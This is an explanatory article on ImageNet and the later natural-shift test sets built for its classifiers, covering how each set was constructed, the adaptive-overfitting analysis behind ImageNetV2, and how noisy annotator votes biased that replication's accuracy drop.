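# Natural shift test sets for ImageNet classifiers: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

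## ImageNet, the later test sets, and what it takes to isolate one shift

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. The name usually refers to a subset of 1,000 classes, also called ImageNet-1k, which was used in an annual competition from 2010 and became a standard benchmark in computer vision. A classifier learns from about 1.28 million training photographs, and researchers then test it on 50,000 validation photographs that were not used in training. Since 2019, several groups have built further test sets for the same classifiers, with pictures that differ slightly or greatly from ImageNet's. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are less accurate on these sets, sometimes far less. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the drop in accuracy alone, because a new test set may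 differ from the old one in what its pictures show and in how its makers chose, labelled and scored them.

### How researchers built ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its classes from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms by concept and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy (a husky is a working dog, and a working dog is a dog). The team searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. Because the engines return a limited number of results, the team also ran queries that added words from the parent concept, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per concept, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

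Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, sorted the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a set of candidates with the definition of one class and picked out the pictures that contained an example of it, whatever else was in the scene. Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes it needed depended on the class. Deng and colleagues had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample from every class, then used those votes to estimate how reliable a given tally was. A picture with two yes votes out of two was 97% likely to be correct for the class "cat" but only 83% likely for "Burmese cat", so candidates for "Burmese cat" went to more workers.

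The competition used a fixed part of this collection. The organisers chose 1,000 classes, none of which contains another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Many are still similar, including 120 breeds of dog. The training set holds 1,281,167 images from the existing collection. For validation and testing, the organisers gathered new images by the same method and split them at random into a validation set of 50,000 (50 per class) and a test set of 100,000, whose labels they did not release. Most later papers report accuracy on the validation set because its labels are public.

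When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. The workers had only confirmed or rejected a label that the search had already proposed, and were not asked what else the picture contained or which object in it mattered most. The named object is therefore nearly always present, but its name may not be the only correct label.

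### Accuracy and two kinds of shift

Each image nevertheless carries a single label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that shows a strawberry and an apple, where an algorithm has no way to tell which of the two to name. The organisers' remedy was to accept up to five answers. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes; top-1 accuracy is the share for which the single highest-scoring class equals the label. The competition ranked entries by top-5 accuracy alone from 2012. Work on the later test sets leans on top-1 accuracy, under which "apple" is simply a mistake. (Multi-label accuracy, a more recent measure, accepts any label that reviewers judge valid for the image.)

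A distribution shift is a difference between the processes that produced the training and test images. ImageNet's own validation set has almost no shift, because the organisers collected it in the same way as the training set. Researchers therefore use it as the baseline, and the accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on this set minus its accuracy on the new test set. A model that scores 80% on the validation set and 65% on the new test set has a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap also varies with the model's baseline accuracy, and a measure called effective robustness corrects for this.

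*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into synthetic and natural. A shift is natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if researchers altered existing images to test robustness. These alterations include corruptions (such as noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression), repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork, and adversarial perturbations, which are very small changes to the pixels, optimised to make a model fail.

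Synthetic shifts make a drop in accuracy easier to explain. Adding fog to a photograph of a bus leaves the bus, its pose, the street and the label unchanged, so the fog accounts for any accuracy the model loses. But synthetic shifts are less relevant to real pictures, which differ in scene, lighting, type of object and many other ways that no one has expressed as a formula. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Natural test sets are closer to the conditions people care about, but they lose most of the experimental control.

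### The five later test sets

The five natural-shift test sets of 2019 and 2020 were built for different purposes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, which repeated the original collection procedure as closely as possible to test whether accuracy would hold up on new images. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, wanted experimental controls, so they paid workers to photograph household objects at home in random poses and rooms and from random viewpoints. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs on which ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, fails. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains depictions other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, cartoons, toys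 and tattoos. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, assembled ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small local patterns.

In the table, an image's selection frequency is the share of crowd workers who, when shown the image and a class, say the image contains that class.

| Test set | Year | Images | Classes | Source | Rule for keeping an image |
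|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, a photo-sharing site; uploads from about the same period as ImageNet's | Selection frequencies match those of the original validation images, class by class; the makers then remove wrong labels by hand |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | New photographs by Mechanical Turk workers in their homes | Validators reject a photograph only if it clearly breaks the instructions, shows private information or is a picture of a screen |
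| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist (a site for wildlife sightings), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo | Two ResNet-50 classifiers fail on all ten crops of the image and give the right class at most 15% confidence; people then choose clear images of a single class |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon"; also an earlier set of line drawings | Crowd workers confirm the class; graduate students check the label and exclude images with several |
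| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images, black and white only, with the query "sketch of" and the class name | The makers delete irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar classes by hand |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier can be scored only on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet's, which leaves roughly 18,000 photographs at the set's average of 160 images per class. The ImageNet-Sketch paper reports 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, but the copy in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 50,889. Where fewer than 50 good sketches remained for a class, Wang and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies, so part of the set is arguably synthetic.

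Papers also use the word "natural" differently. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) lists ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch among the sets of non-natural images, because artists made the pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts both as natural shifts. The second usage fits the definition better, since the definition depends on whether somebody altered an image to build the test, and a painting on Flickr existed before the test did.

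Huang and colleagues also show that using these sets has become standard practice. They compare more than twenty methods for adapting CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to new data while it is in use. They treat image corruptions separately from natural shifts, for which their standard suite is ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and they report an average over these four sets. The average is convenient, but it combines results from a careful replication, drawings, and photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

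### Five questions to ask of a test set

Before putting an accuracy gap down to one kind of change, a reader needs answers to five questions.

1. Did only one property of the images change?
2. Are the new labels as valid as the original ones?
3. Did anyone choose the images by how a model responded to them?
4. Is the task the same, with the same classes and the same scoring?
5. Is the shifted kind of image absent from the model's training data?

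When a new test set changes two properties at once, its accuracy alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the drop. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of mugs photographed from the side on kitchen tables, but only 60% of mugs photographed from above on lawns. The lawns could cause the whole drop, the overhead view could cause it, or each change could be harmless alone and only the combination lower accuracy. More photographs of mugs from above on lawns would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Separating the effects requires photographs of mugs from the side on lawns and from above on tables. Even then, the drop may not divide neatly between the two changes. If accuracy is 75% with lawns alone and 70% with the overhead view alone, the separate losses of 5 and 10 points account for 15 of the 20 points lost, and the remaining 5 come from the combination.

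Real test sets change far more than two properties. Recht and colleagues, who tried to change none, admit that it is unclear which properties of their new images cause the drop in accuracy. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues criticize existing sets for varying time, camera, location and other factors at once in unspecified ways, and they partly address this with two companion sets. One uses storefronts from Google Street View. Its training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new type of camera, and each test set changes the year, the country or the camera while holding the other two fixed. The other does the same for object size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom in clothing photographs. This is the right design, but a single metadata entry can still stand for many visual differences. For example, error rates roughly double on storefronts in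 France, where the architecture and shop design look different.

Holding pose or background fixed between the old test set and the new one means keeping the same mix of poses or backgrounds, even though they vary from image to image. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotators compare each ImageNet validation image with three typical images of its class and mark which of sixteen factors differed. Pose and background each differed in about 80% of the images. Checking that the mix has stayed the same requires measuring it in both sets.

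Differences in label quality can create an accuracy gap between two test sets even when their images are equally hard. If 1% of the old labels and 6% of the new ones are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 99% on the old set and 94% on the new one, and the drop looks like the effect of a shift that does not exist. For this reason, Taori and colleagues restricted their study to natural test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed. Better labels in the new set can instead make the measured gap too small. This may be true of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, whose labels may be better than ImageNet's in this respect: Hendrycks and colleagues tried to exclude images that fit several classes, a precaution not taken for ImageNet. ObjectNet's validators were told to be permissive, because strict checking would have left only the objects that people find easy to recognise.

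Selecting images by how a model responds to them can produce low accuracy whatever the source of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers get about 90% or more of the original ImageNet images right in the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. If someone kept only the original images that a particular ResNet-50 gets wrong, that network would score 0% on them, and other networks with similar weaknesses would also do badly, even though every picture came from ImageNet. Low accuracy on a set built this way therefore combines the effect of unusual photographs with the effect of the filter.

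Changing the task also changes accuracy. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the full ImageNet validation set, but the same kind of network scores 92% on the original ImageNet images of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. The score is higher because Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that are easy to confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Comparing the network's ImageNet-R score with the 76% would therefore understate the gap by 16 points. Taori and colleagues avoid this by restricting the original test set to the new set's classes before comparing. The choice of measure also affects the size of the gap. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 points on ImageNetV2 in top-1 accuracy and 6 in top-5.

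Huang and colleagues report drops relative to the full ImageNet, and in their figures CLIP without any adaptation scores higher on ImageNet-R (74.0%) than on ImageNet (66.7%). One reason is probably that ImageNet-R has fewer and better separated classes. Training data may be another, because a test set is shifted only relative to what a model has already seen. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept photographs and reject paintings and drawings, although a few classes such as "triceratops" still contain many renditions. Collections from the wider internet have no such restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained on about a billion Instagram images did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not credit the improvement to the amount of data, because Instagram contains renditions.

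Copies of the test images can also end up in a training set. ImageNet turned out to overlap with a well-known dataset of bird photographs, which cast doubt on some published results. Barbu and colleagues therefore put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image, to be removed only during testing, so that anyone can search a training set for marked copies. The border does not help find other photographs of the same kind, such as a chair on its side in a bedroom, which a large enough collection from the internet may well contain.

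## The replication of ImageNet's validation set as ImageNetV2

For most of the 2010s, researchers tuned new classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and then reported accuracy on the same images. A test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy on new images only if nobody has used it to choose the model. If researchers keep the designs that score best on it, those designs may score well partly because of quirks in its images, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues wanted to know how much adaptive overfitting a decade of reuse had produced, so they built a second validation set by the original method and tested published models on it.

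There was theoretical reason to expect that reusing the same test set would make measured accuracies unreliable. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the two standard bounds. If someone fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n images, the largest error among the measured accuracies is of the order of √(log k / n). If each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can reach the order of √(k / n). For 500 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 1 and 10 percentage points. Researchers had by then reported hundreds of results on ImageNet, and they had certainly looked at earlier scores when designing new models.

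### Rebuilding the validation set

Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set because most papers tune and report on it. It was also easier to replicate than the training set because the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines. For each class, they searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym and downloaded up to 100 pictures, then ran further queries if this produced too few good ones.

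The ImageNetV2 team collected Flickr photographs from the year after the competition's last data release in July 2012, and from a second year for classes that ran short. Using later photographs allowed for some change over time, which searching the original period would have avoided. But ImageNet might already have used the best pictures from that period, and near-duplicates of its images would have been hard to spot. The team sorted results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order may rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The searches returned 208,145 candidates.

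Mechanical Turk workers then did nearly the same task as ImageNet's original annotators, viewing grids of 48 images for one target class at a time. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid included at least six original validation images, three from the target class and three from a similar class. The team resized the new images to the most common size of the old ones so that the old ones would not stand out. The same workers therefore produced selection frequencies for both old and new images.

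The team needed this common measure because it could not reproduce ImageNet's rule for accepting an image. The ImageNet papers do not give the number of votes required for each class, and a threshold that suited the workers of 2010 to 2012 might have had a different effect with those of 2018. Recht and colleagues instead sorted each class's old images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. They matched each class separately because selection frequencies differ greatly between classes. Workers nearly always selected photographs of African elephants, but many confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. Where a bin ran out of candidates, the team drew from the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the images and made the set slightly easier.

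Finally, members of the team compared every chosen image with a random sample of old images from its class. They replaced pictures that were wrong, blurry, near-duplicates or clearly unlike the old ones, and repeated the process until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" images were museum models or statues. Such decisions are subjective and could have introduced a shift of their own. However, the team saved every revision and later measured accuracy on each. The review had raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so it cannot explain why models do worse on the new set. The team also could not have steered the result, because it measured no model's accuracy until the set was final.

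### Splitting the accuracy gap into three parts

Call the original validation set S and the new one S′. Each is a finite sample from a larger distribution of possible images, D for the old set and D′ for the new. A model's accuracy on D is what it would score on an endless supply of images that someone had collected exactly as S was collected. Recht and colleagues split the accuracy gap as follows (they write it in error rates, which only reverses the signs):

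acc(S) − acc(S′) = (acc(S) − acc(D)) + (acc(D) − acc(D′)) + (acc(D′) − acc(S′))

The equation always holds because the inner terms cancel. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the accuracy a model gains on S because people tuned it to those images. The second is the distribution gap, which reflects any systematic difference between the two ways of collecting images. The third is the generalization gap, which comes from chance alone because nobody had tuned a model on S′. The 10,000 sampled images may happen to be harder or easier than D′ as a whole.

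Chance can be ruled out as the main cause of an 11-point gap. A measured accuracy p on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. For 10,000 images, the standard error is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends at most about 1 point either way, and a 99.99% interval about 2 points. The gap is more than twenty standard errors.

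The other two parts are harder to separate, and Recht and colleagues see no way to do it for a single model. They therefore compared many models from different years. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if reusing those images was inflating scores, the adaptivity gap should have grown over time.

### Results for 67 models

The team tested 64 convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier at the time, from AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, to the best of 2018. It also tested three classifiers of an older type, Fisher vectors, which rely on hand-designed image features.

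Every network lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points of top-1 accuracy, which the paper's abstract gives as 11% to 14%. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate network, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that the winner of the 2013 competition had reached on the original images. The drop is therefore equal to about five years of progress.

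The order of the models hardly changed, and no network moved more than five places. For the networks, a straight line predicts the new top-1 accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original images. The formula predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the network scored 67.0%.

Model rankings have since held under a much larger change of data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs drastically, and the architectures ranked exactly as they do on ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from such results that rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets.

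### What the slope implies about overfitting

Suppose accuracy on the original images rose from 70% to 80% between two generations of networks, and half of this gain came from fitting quirks of the validation set. Accuracy on new images would then rise by only 5 points, so a line plotting new accuracy against original accuracy would have a slope of 0.5. If the whole gain came from such overfitting, the line would be flat.

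Recht and colleagues fitted a line to models' accuracy on the new images against their accuracy on the original ones and found a slope of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19. Each point gained on the original images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones, so the gap shrank as models improved, even though later models had more opportunity to overfit. The team concluded that most of the drop comes from a difference in distribution between the two test sets.

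The slope does not rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. If the first few rounds of tuning had inflated all scores by 5 points and later rounds had added nothing, the line would sit 5 points lower with the same slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, but a clean test would need images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and they knew of none. They recommend that the makers of future benchmarks set some images aside for this purpose.

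One of their follow-up experiments is relevant to the constant form of overfitting. They drew five sets of 50,000 images from the training data, and for each one trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images and the original validation set. If the standard settings for ResNet-50 fitted only the validation images, accuracy should have fallen on these five sets. Instead, top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% on all of them, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. This is good evidence against overfitting to the validation images in particular, but weaker evidence against overfitting to ImageNet as a whole, since researchers also choose settings that give fast training and high accuracy on the training images.

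The same group had first tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points, again smaller for newer and better models. The 2019 paper tested more models and found a slope of 1.69. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, and models have probably been tuned on it more than on ImageNet, so growing overfitting should have been easier to see there.

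The cause of the CIFAR-10 drop is less clear. The team trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely above guessing. This is some evidence against attributing the drop to a difference between the two sets, although 3,200 training images may have been too few for the networks to learn a subtle difference.

### Why reuse did so little harm

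Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why reusing the test set has led to little overfitting, and say that their data give little basis for choosing between them. The first is that researchers may in effect be following an algorithm designed to limit the feedback that competitors can get from a test set. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who proposed the algorithm in *The Ladder* (2015), point out that researchers already do this if they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. The second is that researchers try a narrow range of models. Nearly all of them train networks by similar methods on the same images, so few of the models could exploit the quirks of the test set.

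Mania and colleagues found support for the second explanation in the ImageNet networks' errors. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both classified it correctly or both got it wrong. Across 2,145 pairs of models, the average agreement was 85%, compared with 62% if the models had made their errors independently. When a new model errs on nearly the same images as an old one, evaluating it barely counts as another independent use of the test set.

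They also calculated how many models one could safely test. If nobody looks at earlier scores, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models of typical accuracy on 50,000 images, with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 percentage point of its model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models raises this number roughly fourfold. Researchers do look at earlier scores, however, and the improvement then depends on assumptions about similarity that are harder to check. Mania and colleagues expect that several factors together limit overfitting, including the large number of classes, which *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines.

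*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little sign of substantial overfitting when it compared two rankings from each of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see the public ranking throughout the competition, while the final ranking, which decides the winner, uses a separate test set that is used only once.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately overfitted to the test set. They trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best version once by validation score and once by test score. Across 36,000 trained models, picking by test score inflated accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 both methods picked the same version in nearly half the runs, and the average inflation was about half the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models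 barely changed. The experiment shows that a single round of tuning has a mild effect, but it doesn't show how the effect accumulates over a decade of work by a whole field.

### Three versions of the new test set

If the distribution gap causes the drop, changing how people select the images should change accuracy. Recht and colleagues tested this by drawing three test sets from the same Flickr candidates, each with ten images per class, and removing wrong labels from all three by hand. The table shows the changes in accuracy relative to the original validation set, averaged over the models. Images in the original set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

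| Version | How the team chose images in each class | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change (points) | Top-5 change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same distribution of selection frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

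Accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions, which is as wide as the range across almost all the networks in the study that came after AlexNet. The comparison is unusually well controlled for natural images, because the three versions share the same source, period, annotators and labelling task and differ only in the selection rule. The rule alone can therefore change accuracy by more than the whole gap. Recht and colleagues suggest that small objects, photo filters and unusual poses may make the less popular images hard, but they did not test this.

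The results above and most later papers use MatchedFrequency. A recent example, *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), describes ImageNetV2 as "derived from the same underlying distribution as the original ImageNet". If this were true, the distribution gap would be zero, and all 12 points would have to come from overfitting or chance.

In the table, MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original validation set, so by this measure it should be slightly easier, yet models do much worse on it. Models also do worse on the new images when they are compared with old images of similar selection frequency, by about 20 points in the middle bins and 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest bins. Either the new images are harder in some way that selection frequency does not capture, or the measured frequencies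 are unreliable. Later researchers found that noise in the frequencies had biased the matching. Human accuracy fell much less, with the five labellers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* losing at most 0.9 points on the new images.

### Image difficulty, model skill and the straight line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why 64 networks with different designs could fall on one line, though they present it as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) is below x. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Within a test set, difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

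The classifier's accuracy on the test set is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all images, which one can work out as follows.

1. Let Z be a standard normal variable that is independent of τ. By the definition of Φ, the chance of a correct answer is the probability that Z ≤ s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ ≤ s.
2. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal. Over the whole test set, Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).
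3. Apply the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy. This is the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The transformed accuracy is z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).
4. Write z₁ for the old test set, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and z₂ for the new one, with μ₂ and σ₂². Solve the equation for z₁ to get s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1), and put this into the equation for z₂.

The result is

z₂ = u·z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

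u and v depend only on the two test sets, not on a classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line on the probit scale.

The measured accuracies fit a line better on the probit scale. The weakest Fisher vector classifier scored 21.2% on the original images and 15.0% on the new ones, where the formula with slope 1.11 predicts 3.3%. A line on the probit scale fits all 67 models, from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images.

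The slope of 1.11 is roughly what the probit model predicts for a uniformly harder test set, so it isn't evidence that better networks are more robust. If the new images are as varied as the originals (u = 1) and harder by a fixed amount, chosen to match ResNet-152's drop, the model predicts 42.9% accuracy for AlexNet, a loss of 13.6 points, and 72.8% for PNASNet, a loss of 10.1. Stronger networks lose fewer points because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

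AlexNet scored 44.0%, a little better than predicted, and PNASNet scored 72.2%, a little worse. A probit line through the weakest and strongest of the 67 models has a slope of about 0.93. In the difficulty model, a slope below 1 means that difficulty varies more in the new set than in the old. Slight overfitting that grew over the years would also produce a slope below 1. The data rule out the large, growing overfitting that people had feared, but they don't rule out an increase of a percentage point or two between AlexNet and the networks of 2018.

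Other assumptions also lead to a line, including a different Gaussian model in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the similarity between models instead of a difficulty score. In any pair of the ImageNet models they studied, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and usually on fewer than 5%.

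Suppose the models' successes are nested, so that each better model gets right every image the weaker one does, plus an extra block of images. A new test set may contain more or fewer images like those in each block, but as long as no block grows or shrinks too much relative to the others, the models' accuracies on the two test sets stay near a line. Mania and Sra give an example with three models that score 60%, 70% and 80%, and a shift as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. If the successes are nested, the middle model must stay within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models err independently, it can be 16.3 points away. These are worst cases, and the real networks lie much closer to their line than 5.5 points, so nesting explains why a rough line appears but not why the fit is so tight.

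## Remeasuring the replication: how annotator noise lowered ImageNetV2 accuracy

Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, but classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this loss to the matching step. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy. Because of this noise, ImageNetV2 included new images that people find harder to recognise than the old images they were meant to match. After collecting more votes and correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost by their classifiers remain unexplained.

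### Why equal readings do not mean equal images

Statistic matching means choosing images for a new dataset so that some measured quantity has the same distribution as in the old one. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to repeating a drug trial for a disease that becomes more common with age. The new patients must have the same mix of ages as the old ones for the trials to be comparable. Unlike a patient's age, an image's selection frequency is not known exactly. Its true value is the share of workers who would select the image if an unlimited number were asked. The observed value, or reading, is the share among the ten or so who were asked. If the true value is 0.6, eight or more of ten workers will select the image about one time in six.

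For any single image, these errors average out to zero. They do not average out for a group of images that someone has picked because of their readings. The Flickr candidates were raw search results, many of them poor examples of their class, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the poor examples from theirs. A Flickr candidate with a reading of 0.75 is therefore more likely to be a mediocre image that got a few lucky votes than an excellent one that missed a few, simply because the pool contains more mediocre images. For an ImageNet image with the same reading, the opposite is more likely. In the terms of Bayes' rule, with s for the true selection frequency,

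p(s | reading) ∝ p(s) × p(reading | s)

The last factor is the same for both images, but p(s), the distribution of true values in the collection each image came from, differs.

The same reasoning applies to low readings. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that every ImageNet image has already passed one round of checking, so a low reading from new workers is probably too low.

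Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that match pile A by landing heads all ten times. One fair coin in 1,024 does this by luck, so a pile of 10,240 would supply about ten matches. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones but would land heads only about five times in another ten flips, and only new flips would show the difference. For the same reason, the nearly equal average selection frequencies of ImageNetV2 (0.73) and the original images (0.71) were not evidence of a good match, since Recht and colleagues had calculated them from the same votes they used to choose the images.

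### The size of the bias in a simple model

To show how much difference the noise can make, Engstrom and colleagues assume, for convenience, that true selection frequencies follow beta distributions. A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), covers values between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β). They use Beta(α, β) for the Flickr candidates and Beta(α + 1, β), which puts more weight on higher values, for the ImageNet images. With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the ImageNet images. The effect of matching with ten workers then follows in four steps.

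1. The density of true frequencies is 6s(1 − s) for the candidates and 12s²(1 − s) for ImageNet, and the ratio of the second to the first is 2s. Anyone who knew s for every candidate could reproduce ImageNet's distribution exactly by keeping candidates in proportion to 2s.
2. In practice, only the number of votes k out of ten is known. Among candidates with k votes, the average of s is (k + 2)/14, a standard result for beta distributions. The ratio of ImageNet images to candidates at k votes is the average of 2s among those candidates, which is (k + 2)/7. Matching on votes keeps candidates in this proportion.
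3. A candidate with true frequency s receives 10s votes on average, so matching keeps such candidates in proportion to (10s + 2)/7.
4. This equals 5/7 × 2s + 2/7 × 1. Keeping candidates in proportion to 2s gives the intended distribution, and keeping all of them equally often gives the raw pool.

The new dataset is therefore 5/7 the intended distribution and 2/7 the raw pool. Its average true frequency is 5/7 × 0.6 + 2/7 × 0.5 = 0.571 instead of 0.600, although its average measured frequency is still exactly 0.600. A candidate that no worker would ever select deliberately (s = 0) should never be included, but the matching keeps it 2/7 as often as an average candidate.

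For n workers, the share of the intended distribution is n/(n + α + β). With 40 workers, this share is 40/44, or 10/11, and the average true frequency rises to 0.591. The shortfall is about a third of what it was with ten workers, but no finite number of workers removes it.

Under the same model, an image with seven votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 9/14 (0.643) if it is a candidate and 10/15 (0.667) if it comes from ImageNet. This explains, at least in direction, why classifiers did worse on new images than on old ones with similar observed frequencies.

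Recht and colleagues sorted readings into five bins per class instead of matching exact vote counts, so the model only approximates their procedure. Wide bins could add their own bias if, within a bin, the Flickr images cluster near the lower edge and the ImageNet images near the upper edge. Engstrom and colleagues think this effect was small on average because the average readings of the two sets were so close.

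### New votes from 40 workers

As a test, Engstrom and colleagues flipped the coins again by collecting new votes from 40 workers per image on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. They kept the earlier format of 48-picture grids, but each grid now held ten original images of the target class, ten ImageNetV2 images, 22 Flickr candidates and six pictures of other classes to check attention. The workers were not told which set a picture came from.

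Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. The new images, which had appeared to lead by 2 points, now trailed by 4.5.

Both figures are well above the 71% and 73% of the first experiment, probably because the second had stricter conditions. Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks, paid about twice as much per grid and shuffled the pictures for each worker. They also stopped anyone from judging the same image twice, whereas 5.6% of the votes in the first experiment came from workers who had done so. The grids also contained more good examples, which may have made workers more willing to select images. Careless voting in the first experiment could have hidden part of a real difference between the two sets, but it seems less likely to have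 reversed which set scored higher, unless workers were careless about one set in particular.

### Checks on the original votes

Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected, so differences between the two experiments cannot explain it. They repeated the matching with fewer votes per image, which adds noise and should widen the accuracy gap if noise causes part of it. The gap was about 12 points with ten votes per image and 14 with five, and it showed no sign of levelling off at ten.

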